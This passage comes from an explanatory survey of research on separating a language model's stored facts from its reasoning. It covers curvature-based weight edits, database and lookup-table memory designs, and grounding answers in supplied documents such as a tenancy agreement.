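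The main test was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For the version of Qwen with 7 billion weights, reasoning corrected wrong answers on 11.8% of the questions and changed correct answers to wrong ones on 7.7%, so accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.8%. The effect varied widely by subject. Averaged over all the models, accuracy rose by 19.0 percentage points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but fell by 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science.

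Larger models improved mostly on the quick answers. Qwen with 32 billion weights beat the 1.5-billion version by 25.6 points without reasoning, while its gain from reasoning was only 5.4 points larger. These results contradict the paper's own conclusion that reasoning benefits more from size. They fit the idea that storing facts takes more weights than reasoning does. But a model that already answers 80% of the questions correctly has few errors left for reasoning to correct, so the method may understate how well large models reason.

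The subtraction also doesn't isolate reasoning, because a model that answers immediately may still do some reasoning inside the network, and a reasoning trace can help a model recall facts as well as reason about them.

Yang and colleagues then compared the network's internal numbers under the two prompts. These were similar in the early layers and diverged in the later ones, so they conclude that knowledge sits mainly in the early layers and reasoning in the later ones. A simpler explanation is that later layers prepare the next token, and one prompt calls for an answer while the other calls for the start of an explanation. The later layers would therefore probably diverge wherever the reasoning took place.

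Other researchers have looked for directions in a model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while answering. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes earlier work by Hong and colleagues in which a single direction separated questions that call for reasoning from those that call for recall. In *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), keeping only one or two directions at a middle layer left accuracy on syllogisms near normal but badly disrupted the prediction of ordinary text. Removing the same directions reduced accuracy on syllogisms and left text prediction largely intact. This is good evidence that some logical judgments have their own pathway. But activations change with every question, so removing a direction from them doesn't delete a stored fact or show which weights hold it.

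### Labelled steps

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, trained models to announce whether they were about to recall something or reason about it. They prepared the training data as follows:

1. GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step solution to each question, marked every step as "memory" or "reason", and rewrote the memory steps as factual questions.
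2. GPT-4o answered those factual questions separately, and its answers replaced the original memory steps.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on the results, with special marker tokens before each step.

One question was whether mixed martial arts is totally original compared with the Roman Colosseum games. The memory steps describe the two kinds of combat, and the reasoning steps compare them.

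The table shows how much the markers helped Llama 3.1 8B on two multiple-choice tests, one on common sense and one on popular misconceptions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o's steps, no markers | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o's steps, markers shuffled | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o's steps, correct markers | 82.3% | 86.6% |

Correct markers raised scores by less than three points over shuffled ones on each test. On TruthfulQA, the researchers tested on only a fifth of the 817 questions, so the difference is about four questions. GPT-4o's worked steps account for roughly another three points, so much of the improvement does not come from distinguishing recall from reasoning.

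The labels were fairly accurate. Across three tests, GPT-4o-mini judged that 89–94% of the memory steps contained facts and that 71–78% of the reasoning steps contained reasoning. However, the tested model did nearly as well without this training after seeing one example, at 83–93% for memory steps and 62–74% for reasoning steps.

Jin and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the cause of each wrong answer. It gave reasoning as the cause of 98% of the errors on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step questions, and of almost 80% on the other two tests. These tests rely largely on common knowledge, so the results don't mean that recall is nearly solved. One question, for example, asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure (a bank).

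Labels of this kind could help a reader find the claims that need checking. But a model can put an invented date after a memory marker as easily as a real one, so a label doesn't make a claim true. The labels also don't remove any facts from the model, which still recalls them from the same weights.

### What curvature measures

The most direct attempt to separate facts from reasoning in a model's weights comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the weights that a model uses mainly to recite memorized text. Goodfire's summary for general readers, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, connects the work to Karpathy's cognitive core.

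The method depends on the loss, the number that training tries to lower. Loss is high when a model gives a low probability to the tokens that actually come next. In a trained model, nudging the weights usually raises the loss, but by very different amounts depending on the direction, meaning which weights go up or down and in what proportion. Curvature measures this sensitivity. For a small step of size s in a direction with curvature c,

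rise in loss ≈ ½ × c × s²

A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

Earlier research linked memorization to high curvature, because a small change in the weights can ruin a model's recitation of a particular passage. Merullo and colleagues average over many texts, which reverses the relationship. For example, if a nudge to the weights in one direction raises the loss on a memorized poem by 5 and has no effect on 9,999 other texts, the average rise is 0.0005. If a nudge in another direction disturbs the model's grammar and raises the loss on every text by 0.1, the average rise is 200 times as large, even though the loss on the poem rises far less. Average curvature is therefore lower in directions that serve a few memorized texts than in directions that serve many texts.

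### How the edit works

A network's weights are arranged in large grids, or matrices. To edit one, the researchers take these steps:

1. They run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record the inputs to the matrix. They also record the gradients at its output, which measure how the loss would respond if the output changed.
2. They find the main patterns in each set of records. Input pattern vⱼ has strength qⱼ, and gradient pattern uᵢ has strength pᵢ.
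3. They rewrite the matrix W as a sum of components, one for each pair of patterns: W = Σ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ. The estimated curvature of each component is pᵢ × qⱼ.
4. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if the gradient patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and the input patterns have strengths 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total, so an edit that keeps 60% of the curvature would delete the other three.

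The researchers chose this share for Olmo 2 7B and edited matrices in only three of its 32 layers. The edit itself doesn't require a list of texts to forget, but they used passages the model was known to have memorized to decide which layers to edit and how much to cut.

### What the model lost

The table shows the share of its original score that the model kept on each kind of task, with one example of each.

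| Task | Share of original score | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% | Historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |

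The two TriviaQA results are encouraging for the cognitive core. After the edit, the model's score fell 13 points when it had to rely on stored knowledge but only four when it had a source to read. Still, the results form a gradient, with no clean divide between memory and reasoning. The model kept roughly three-quarters or more of its closed-book performance but lost up to a third of its performance in arithmetic, which most people would call reasoning.

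For example, the edited model failed a word problem in which Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. It wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found 80 sheep in Charleston and 160 in Toulouse. But it then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220, where the original had given 260.

The model could still plan the calculation but got the sum wrong. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it may have memorized sums, or that exact calculation may need specialized directions that few other tasks use. Accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science questions from the same test stayed at about 26%. Accuracy at counting objects also fell, from 62.4% to 39.6%.

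The evidence that the edit improves logic is weaker. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edited model, unlike the original, correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False" as false. But it makes two mistakes that cancel out, evaluating "False or not (True)" as true and getting the order of operations wrong. Across 27 varied reasoning tasks, the average score fell slightly, from 49.9% to 47.5%.

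The model lost rare facts first. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. Accuracy on company chief executives, one of the rarest kinds, fell by 78%. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) describes a similar pattern in an earlier Olmo model, where standard methods of deleting knowledge erased rare facts more easily than frequent ones.

This order suits Karpathy's plan to remove only esoteric facts. Losing arithmetic is a problem for the plan, though a calculator could partly make up for it.

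### Memory or fragility

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the edit, but other research raises doubts about what it removes. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models using seven methods. Four of the methods were random, such as adding noise to the weights or deleting whole layers, and three were standard ways of making models smaller.

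On tasks with short answers, models lost abilities in nearly the same order whatever the damage. The median correlation between two kinds of random damage to the same model was 0.90. Rare facts failed before common ones under all seven methods, and sums became more fragile with each added number. The edited Olmo model might therefore have lost rare facts and sums because these are easily damaged, not because the edit was made where memory is stored.

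Merullo and colleagues' comparisons suggest that general damage to the model does not fully explain the curvature edit's effect on facts and arithmetic. They also tested BalancedSubnet, a method that trains a model to fail on chosen passages. Both methods made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, BalancedSubnet slightly more so. Yet BalancedSubnet left scores of 76.6% on TriviaQA and 61.0% on GSM8K, well above those after the curvature edit, and did slightly more harm on the 27 reasoning tasks. Deleting random components from the same three layers would be a better test.

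Low-curvature directions also have uses other than memory. In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) confined fine-tuning to these directions and taught models mathematics and coding with less harm to their general knowledge than other methods caused. They used the same approach to make models forget chosen material. These directions may have in common only that small changes along them have little effect on how the model handles most text. Merullo and colleagues similarly acknowledge that rarely used directions might hold precise and sophisticated machinery rather than memories.

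Some studies find the reverse pattern. *UniComp* (2026) reports that shrinking Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B harmed reasoning more than knowledge. The difference may come partly from the tests. Wang and Bagci point out that studies often measure the supposedly robust ability with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25–50%. If a model falls from 60% to 55% on two-option questions, it keeps 92% of its score but loses half its advantage over guessing. *UniComp*'s knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so they can hide a loss of facts that free-form questions would reveal.

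Reasoning may not be a single thing, either. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six large models. Disrupting them lowered accuracy by 25.9% on tasks of the same kind but by only 2.5% on others. Language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning used largely different neurons, but the study did not include stored facts as a category. Arithmetic shared many neurons with logic and code, whereas the curvature edit separated arithmetic from logic. The boundary therefore depends on whether researchers divide the network by neurons or by directions in the weights.

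### Deleting chosen facts

Developers might instead try to find and delete individual facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each seem to give access to the model's knowledge of one person or thing. Suppressing such a neuron erased the model's recall of that subject and left others intact, though the evidence was less clear in other model families. But *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that the same fact can depend on different weights in different tasks. Even if a model could no longer recall a deleted fact when asked one kind of question, it might still use that fact to answer another kind.

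In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) tried to produce a "pure neural logic core" by training facts, 15 well-known pairs of cities and countries, out of a model with half a billion weights. The training penalized the right answer when the model had no source and rewarded it when the source was in the context. It also made the facts harder for a probe to read from one of the later layers.

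Closed-book recall fell from 100% to zero, while open-book accuracy was 100%. The probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, which is what guessing among 15 answers would give. This shows that a model can stop reciting a fact and still read it from a supplied text. But Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the facts may survive in other layers or in a form the probe can't detect. Their evidence about reasoning consists of sample answers to mathematics problems, in which the edited model wrote more numbered steps. They report no mathematics scores, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's reasoning improved or even stayed the same.

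### What replaces a lost fact

None of this work on deleting facts tests whether the model answers "I don't know" afterwards. *Digital Metabolism* penalized the model for naming the right country but did not reward it for abstaining. The edited model still represented the cities as cities but no longer distinguished between them. A model in that state can identify the kind of answer a question needs but not the answer itself, which is enough to make a plausible guess.

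The curvature edit produced some inventions of this kind. When Merullo and colleagues gave Olmo 2 7B the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four," the original model continued with "Privet Drive" and the rest of the sentence. The edited model added "London", which is not in the book. A smaller edited model placed the family in "the village of Barnsley". Because the models were continuing a text rather than answering questions, these examples don't give a hallucination rate. But if the edited model guessed whenever it had lost a TriviaQA answer, it would give about 13 more false answers per 100 questions.

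Post-training could teach the edited model to abstain or look things up, but it might also undo the edit. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect memorized text to resurface if the model is trained further. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and suggests training useful abilities such as arithmetic back in after the edit. Developers would then have to check that this training had not also restored the deleted facts, which they would not have to do with a purpose-built memory that they could detach.

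## Models designed to keep facts outside their main weights

Developers can train a model from the start to keep many of its facts outside its main weights, instead of editing an ordinary model after training. Large Memory Language Models look facts up in a database of text. Engram adds huge tables of learned numbers to the network and uses the last few tokens to look up entries. Hierarchical memories attach a small block of extra weights that suits the topic of the question. These designs differ in whether a person can read and change a stored fact, and in what happens when a fact is missing.

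### A database the model can search

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, explain their design with a sentence that gives Napoleon's date of birth (15 August 1769), birthplace (Ajaccio in Corsica) and mother (Letizia Bonaparte). Everyone has a mother, a birthplace and a date of birth, so a model can use that pattern constantly. The particular date, town and mother's name belong to Napoleon. Large Memory Language Models, also known as Limited Memory Language Models, keep the general pattern in their weights and look up the details. The researchers built them as follows:

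1. **Annotation.** GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of passages, each as an entity, a relation and a value (Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769). GPT-4o could see the whole passage, so some of its lookups depended on words that came later, which a model writing from left to right wouldn't have. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B briefly on the annotations and discarded the 10% of lookups that it found hardest to predict. A second copy learned from the rest and annotated about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
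2. **Database.** The annotations gave 54.6 million facts about 9.5 million entities.
3. **Training text.** Each lookup goes just before the fact it concerns. The example becomes "Napoleon was born on", a lookup of Napoleon's birth date, the value the database returns, and then the date again as part of the sentence.
4. **Answering.** When the model writes a lookup, software finds the database entry closest to it in meaning and inserts that entry's value. The model continues from there.

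Training adjusts the weights to lower the usual loss, but leaves out the values that come from the database:

loss = −Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens), over every token except the returned values

The model therefore gains nothing by predicting Napoleon's birth date from memory. It is still trained to write the date in the sentence, but by then the date is in its context, so it only has to copy it. It also learns when to write a lookup and how to phrase one.

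A rough calculation shows why a small model needs this help. *KARLA* (2026), which describes a related method for users who already have a database, cites an estimate that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 382 million weights could store 764 million bits, or 14 for each of the 54.6 million facts. Fourteen bits can distinguish about 16,000 values, but the database contains 16.2 million different ones. Common values such as "American" need fewer bits, but the model also needs room for grammar and everything else.

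Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 to 382 million weights on the annotated text, and ordinary models of the same sizes on the original text. The table compares the largest pair with LLaMA2-7B, an older model from Meta with about 18 times as many weights. FactScore splits a biography into separate claims and measures how many a trusted source supports. T-REx tests how well a model completes factual sentences, such as one giving a person's occupation.

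| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million weights | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Large Memory Language Model, 382 million weights | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| The same model with the database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 34.0% | 60.5% |

The database more than doubled the small model's precision, but about two-thirds of its claims were still unsupported. The published counts show about 11 supported claims per biography, up from 5, and 23 unsupported ones, down from 27. The researchers raised the probability of the lookup markers when the models wrote biographies, so the results don't show how often the models would search otherwise.

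With the database off, the model did worse than the ordinary one on both tests, which is good evidence that training had kept some facts out of its weights. The separation was incomplete, however. The model could still finish 38.5% of the T-REx sentences, though it may have guessed some of those from the wording.

The evidence that reasoning survived is much weaker. On five tests of common sense and elementary science, the 382-million-weight model with the database design averaged 37.8%, and the one without it averaged 37.7%. Random guessing would average 30.7%, so neither model showed much reasoning ability that could have been lost.

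Zhao and colleagues also compared their design with ordinary retrieval of whole passages. For models with 355 million weights, retrieval scored lower on biographies (20.1% against 23.9%) but much higher on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%). The comparison is loose because the retrieval system used OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained on different text and was not trained to use the passages. Retrieval can also be combined with a database of single facts.

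*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group at Cornell, drops the fixed format of entity, relation and value. When the model needs a fact, it writes a single marker, and its internal numbers at that point serve as the search query. The software then inserts the closest match from about 240 million snippets of Wikipedia text. A version with 360 million weights scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary model trained on the same text. With the snippets switched off, the Co-LMLM version scored 0.5.

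Feldman and colleagues point out that 21.7 is about level with GPT-4o mini's score and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This is better evidence of the value of a database than of the small model's ability, because the test measures what the other models can recall from their weights. On biographies, the new design's FactScore was 33% to 35%, little better than the original's best result.

### Tables inside the network

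Engram, which researchers at Peking University and DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, stores learned numbers rather than text. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that an ordinary network wastes effort on recognizing familiar phrases. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the first layers represent only Wales the country, later ones the title, and the sixth Diana herself. A table could supply the result at once. At the layers where the researchers install it, Engram works like this:

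1. For each token, it takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula, called a hash, converts each of these short sequences into row numbers in several tables.
3. The rows contain numbers that the model learned in training. From them the network computes a key k, which describes what the rows are about, and a value v, which is what they contribute.
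4. A gate compares the key with h, the network's current summary of the text, and scales the value:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

contribution = gate × v

In this formula, d is the number of entries in each of the vectors h and k, which are first scaled to a standard size, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate is needed because unrelated phrases can share a row and one phrase can have several meanings. If the rows don't suit the context, the gate should be close to 0. Its value was high at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", but also for "By the way", so the tables seem to store stock phrases as well as facts.

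To test the design, Cheng and colleagues trained two models, each with 26.7 billion weights, on the same 262 billion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few of these blocks for each token. The ordinary model selected from 72 experts. The other selected from 55 and used the 5.7 billion weights this freed for its tables. Both models used the same number of weights per token.

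| Test | Ordinary model | Engram model |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, reasoning | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| MATH, mathematics | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA, general facts | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA, mostly obscure facts | 19.2% | 19.4% |

Surprisingly, the tables helped reasoning more than recall. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the tables leave the early layers with less routine work. The numbers computed at the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled those at about the twelfth layer of the ordinary model, as if the network had become deeper.

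This fits Karpathy's view that memory takes up capacity a model could use for thinking, but it doesn't favour a small core with an enormous memory. In experiments with smaller models, the best balance gave the tables only 20–25% of the weights that are inactive for any given token, and the loss rose as the tables displaced more experts beyond that. The comparison included only one large model of each kind, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

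The researchers then switched off the tables' output without retraining the model. The model kept 29–44% of its original scores on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text. The curvature edit to Olmo 2 produced a similar pattern, but the gap between closed-book and open-book questions was much smaller.

Cheng and colleagues warn that the model was always trained with its tables, so removing them puts the rest of the network in a state it was not trained to handle. This could add noise to results on tasks that mix several abilities, so they concentrate on recall and reading. The test does not establish how well the model would reason without its tables.

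Measuring recall after removing the tables may also overstate how many facts they contain. If the tables help the network recognize Diana, removing them could block access to facts about her that the main weights still hold. A large drop in recall therefore shows that the model depends on the tables, but it doesn't show that they stored every missing fact.

### Released models with lookup tables

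Two Chinese companies adopted this kind of memory within months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report for a model DeepSeek released in September, describes Engram tables with 196 billion weights. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, similar tables hold 51.2 billion of about 177 billion weights, according to *Millie 2* (2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) justifies the tables by their efficiency. They add capacity with almost no extra computation, and they can sit in ordinary computer memory because the software can identify in advance which rows it will need.

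In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much these models depend on their tables by setting every row to zero. The scores without tables below are the scores with tables minus the losses they report.

| Test | DeepSeek, with tables | DeepSeek, without | Qwen, with tables | Qwen, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4% | 15.6% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 75.4% | 65.7% |
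| NQ-open, questions people typed into Google | 32.7% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| CMMLU, Chinese multiple-choice questions | 89.5% | 81.4% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

DeepSeek's model lost 70% of its score on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, but only 17% on TriviaQA. The original Engram model had lost 71% on TriviaQA. The released model therefore seems to hold many better-known facts in its main weights and to use its tables mostly for obscure ones. This is close to the division Karpathy proposes, although the main network is far larger than the core he imagines. Qwen's model depends on its tables much less.

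None of these four tests isolates reasoning, so they can't show how much of it would remain. Chen and colleagues also cite a study that found such tables help with some scientific reasoning problems and hurt with others.

### Memory blocks for each topic

Researchers at Apple divide memory by topic instead of by phrase. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026; first version October 2025) combines a small main model with a large bank of extra weights. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by similarity, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the split twice more. Most of their models use the first three levels, which have 16, 256 and 4,096 groups, and each group has its own block of weights.

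When a question arrives, software finds the closest group at each of three levels and attaches those groups' blocks to the model's feed-forward layers. A question about hafnium might bring in blocks for science, chemistry and metals. For a main model with 160 million weights, the three blocks have 13.8, 3.4 and 0.9 million weights, about 18 million of the bank's 4.6 billion. Training updates a block only on documents from its own group, so unrelated text doesn't overwrite what it has learned.

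The table gives average scores on seven tests that require specific knowledge, including TriviaQA. For the middle column, the researchers replaced the topic blocks with a generic block of the same size. This controls for the extra weights and the additional training, which was as long as the entire training of the models in the first column.

| Weights in main model | Main model alone | With a generic block | With topic blocks |
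|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

With its topic blocks, the smallest model nearly matched an ordinary model more than twice its size. On six tests of reading and common sense, choosing the blocks by topic added only 0.8 percentage points for the smallest model and 0.1 for the largest. The models had used the generic block during training, so this comparison largely avoids the problem that Cheng and colleagues identified in their removal test. It is the cleanest evidence from these designs that a model can keep specific facts apart from general abilities. This evidence doesn't extend to difficult reasoning, which Pouransari and colleagues leave to future work.

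Topic blocks helped most with rare facts. They raised the 1.4-billion-weight model's accuracy from 17% to 83% on the atomic numbers of the roughly 24 chemical elements that appear least often in the training text. For the 410-million-weight model, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%, so these facts were concentrated in a small part of the bank.

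Developers can also add topic blocks to an existing model without changing its original weights. The blocks raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 with half a billion weights on atomic numbers from 53.4% to 90.4%. On specific knowledge, the blocks did better than basic retrieval from Wikipedia. The 410-million-weight model scored 44.5% with the blocks, 41.6% with retrieval and 45.7% with both.

### Reading and changing a stored fact

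Only the text database lets a person look up one fact and correct it.

| Design | Where it keeps facts | Can a person read and edit one fact? | What the model receives if the fact is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Memory Language Models | Text entries in a database | Yes | The word "unknown", nothing, or a poor match |
| Co-LMLM | Text snippets with a numerical index | Yes, though nobody can read the index | The closest snippet |
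| Engram | Rows of learned numbers | No | Rows that may belong to other phrases |
| Hierarchical memories | Blocks of weights, one per topic | No, but a developer can remove a whole topic | The blocks for the closest topics |

If Napoleon's birth date is wrong in the database, an editor can replace it without retraining anything. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After they removed the entries for 5% of the material, a statistical test on the deleted facts could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned them, and its other abilities did not get worse. A standard method that removes facts by retraining the weights made the model worse in other ways.

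However, editing the database can't correct facts that remain in the weights. To delete a fact, one must remove every entry that states or implies it, and those entries may use different names for the same person or relation.

Engram's tables don't allow such edits, because one row can serve many phrases and several rows contribute to each one. Topic blocks give developers somewhat more control. But with 3.2 billion documents divided among 4,096 groups, each group averages about 780,000 documents, so even the narrowest block these models use holds far more than one fact.

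### What happens when a fact is missing

In principle, a database makes it possible to detect when a fact is missing, because software can report that a search found nothing. Zhao and colleagues' system rejects any match with a similarity below 0.6. When the model is writing a biography, the software then inserts the word "unknown". In the T-REx test, the model instead continues from its weights, which encourages guessing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model has not been trained to respond to "unknown" and leave this to future work.

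The training method explains the omission. Every lookup in the training text was for a fact that the text then stated, so every search succeeded. The model learned to copy a value and continue, but it never saw an example where it should have left the fact out or said it was unavailable.

A search can also return something that doesn't fit the sentence. Asked for a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the 176-million-weight model looked up the club he joined when the sentence needed a date. The database returned "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "July 30, 2015". The 382-million-weight model looked up the year he joined a club, received the same club name, and wrote "2013". The ordinary models did far worse, describing Ko Itakura as an ancient settlement and as a pop album. Still, the database models filled the gap with a plausible date, as an ordinary model would, and a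 reader might trust that date more because it appears next to a lookup.

Co-LMLM has no equivalent of "unknown" and inserts the closest snippet whenever it searches. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong snippet. Fewer came from failing to search, and it rarely misused a correct snippet. Forcing it to search before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model doesn't reliably detect when it needs a fact, an ability a cognitive core would depend on.

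Engram's lookup can't show that a fact is missing, because the hash gives row numbers for any sequence of tokens, including an invented name. The gate may not provide a useful warning either. It is meant to stay nearly closed when the rows don't suit the context, but an experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that it doesn't track whether the retrieved content is accurate. They compressed the tables of DeepSeek's model to about one bit per number, which damaged the contents but left the gates almost unchanged. The original model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*, while the compressed one named Ellen Gilchrist. In the original model, the gate was most open on the title, where an error in the table does the most harm.

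Chen and colleagues report that when they set all the tables to zero, "the answers stay well formed, but the facts are wrong". If the model guessed every time it lost an answer, its fall of 36.8 points on PopQA would mean about 37 more false answers per 100 questions. Hierarchical memories have a similar weakness, because the software always attaches the closest topic blocks, whether or not they contain the fact. Pouransari and colleagues found that fetching the wrong blocks left overall scores no worse than having no memory, but those scores don't show whether the model became more cautious.

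The main results for all these designs count right answers or supported claims, and don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Even the TOFU result doesn't show whether a model would abstain, since one that never learned about an author may invent details when asked. FactScore's usual version also penalizes short biographies, so a model can lower its score by leaving out what it can't find. A more direct test would delete entries from the database, ask about them, and count how often the model says it doesn't know. Developers could prepare a model for that test by including examples in its training text where a failed search is followed by a statement that the fact is unavailable.

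## Answering from material the user supplies

A simpler way to separate knowledge from reasoning needs no change to the model. The user supplies a document with the question, and the model is instructed to take its facts from the document and use its own abilities only to read and reason. Unlike a database built in during training, this works with almost any chatbot, and users can choose a source they trust. But the model's stored knowledge is still in its weights, and it stays out of the answer only if the model follows the instructions. Even when the document contains the answer, the model may misread a passage, overlook a condition or add something from memory.

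### True, faithful and relevant

Grounding means basing an answer on identified source material. A grounded answer is faithful, meaning that the material supports it, but it may still be false or fail to address the question. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy described in a research report. A reply that wind energy is clean and renewable but "has some challenges too" is true and faithful, but almost useless to someone who wanted the report's details.

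Suppose a tenancy agreement wrongly lists a gas boiler in a flat that has electric heating. The answer "The flat has a gas boiler" is faithful to the agreement but false. Adding "according to the agreement" makes the answer true as well, because it is then a claim about the document. Attribution therefore removes much of the conflict between faithfulness and truth, though the tenant may still be misled about the heating.

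An answer may also join two passages. If one clause requires the tenant to pay for repairs under £100 and another prices a new lock at £80, the tenant pays for the lock, though neither clause states this. It seems reasonable to call such an answer faithful if a careful reader could work it out from the document. Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, applies a stricter rule in its test of summaries, where the prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer."

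Common knowledge causes a similar problem. If an agreement says rent is due on the last day of each month, an answer that gives 30 April relies on the length of April, which the agreement doesn't state. Cheng and colleagues allow claims that "do not require grounding", and some exemption is unavoidable, since no document explains every word it uses. But it's hard to decide what to exempt. The length of April is safe to assume, but the deadline for landlords to return deposits varies from place to place, so it needs a source.

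The most troublesome case is a summary that misleads by omission. Suppose the agreement lets the tenant leave early on two months' notice, but not while any rent is unpaid. A summary that mentions only the notice period is faithful in every sentence, but it would mislead a tenant who owes rent. Checking each sentence against the source can't reveal the omission. Someone has to list the essential points in the source and check whether the answer includes them.

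Cheng and colleagues do this in a separate test with questions about images. People list the essential facts for each question, and a response passes only if it covers most of them and contradicts nothing. Gemini 3 Pro covered most of the facts in 68.4% of its responses and contradicted nothing in 57.3%, but did both in 46.1%.

### A question about a tenancy agreement

An invented agreement contains these clauses among many others:

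- Clause 3: The tenancy lasts twelve months from 1 March.
- Clause 14: The tenant may end the tenancy on any date after the first six months by giving at least two months' written notice.
- Clause 15: Clause 14 does not apply while any rent is unpaid.
- Clause 22: Notice sent by email counts as received on the following day.

The tenant asks, "Can I leave on 30 November, and when do I have to email my notice?" A careful system would answer as follows:

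1. It chooses the passages. An ordinary agreement fits easily in the context of a current model, so the safest choice is to include all of it. A large collection of documents requires retrieval, which can miss something important. A search for "leave early" would probably find clause 14, but it could miss clause 22, which concerns email.
2. It places the passages in the context. Each clause keeps its number and exact wording, and a label identifies the agreement and its date, so that the model doesn't confuse it with an earlier draft.
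3. It instructs the model to answer from the agreement, give a clause for each claim and show any calculation.
4. It ties each claim in the answer to the words that support it.
5. It checks each claim, then looks through the agreement for relevant conditions that the answer left out.

The table shows the last two steps for one possible answer.

| Claim in the answer | Supporting clauses | Result of the check |
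|---|---|---|
| You can leave on 30 November | 3 and 14 | Supported, since the first six months end on 31 August |
| This applies only if you owe no rent | 15 | Supported directly |
| The landlord must receive your notice by 30 September | 14 | Supported by counting back two months |
| You must email it by 29 September | 14 and 22 | Supported only by the two clauses together |
| You will get your deposit back within 14 days | None | Not supported, so remove it or label it |

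The claim about the deposit may be true where the tenant lives, but the model must have taken it from its stored knowledge or made it up. The date of 29 September needs more reasoning than any other part of the answer, and a system that could only copy sentences would never produce it.

The checks differ in difficulty. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the agreement. Deciding whether the quotation supports the claim takes judgment, because a model could quote clause 14 accurately to support the false claim that the tenant can leave at any time. Finding omissions takes the most work, because the checker has to read passages that aren't mentioned in the answer.

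### What to tell the model

People who build these systems disagree about how strict the instructions should be. The strictest instruction is to answer only from the source. The user can then check every claim against one document, and anything from memory counts as an error, which makes this the natural rule for a test of faithfulness. But it prevents the model from explaining a legal term that the agreement leaves undefined, or warning that local law might override a clause. It also can't stop the model from using its weights to interpret the text, because they supply its understanding of words such as "tenant".

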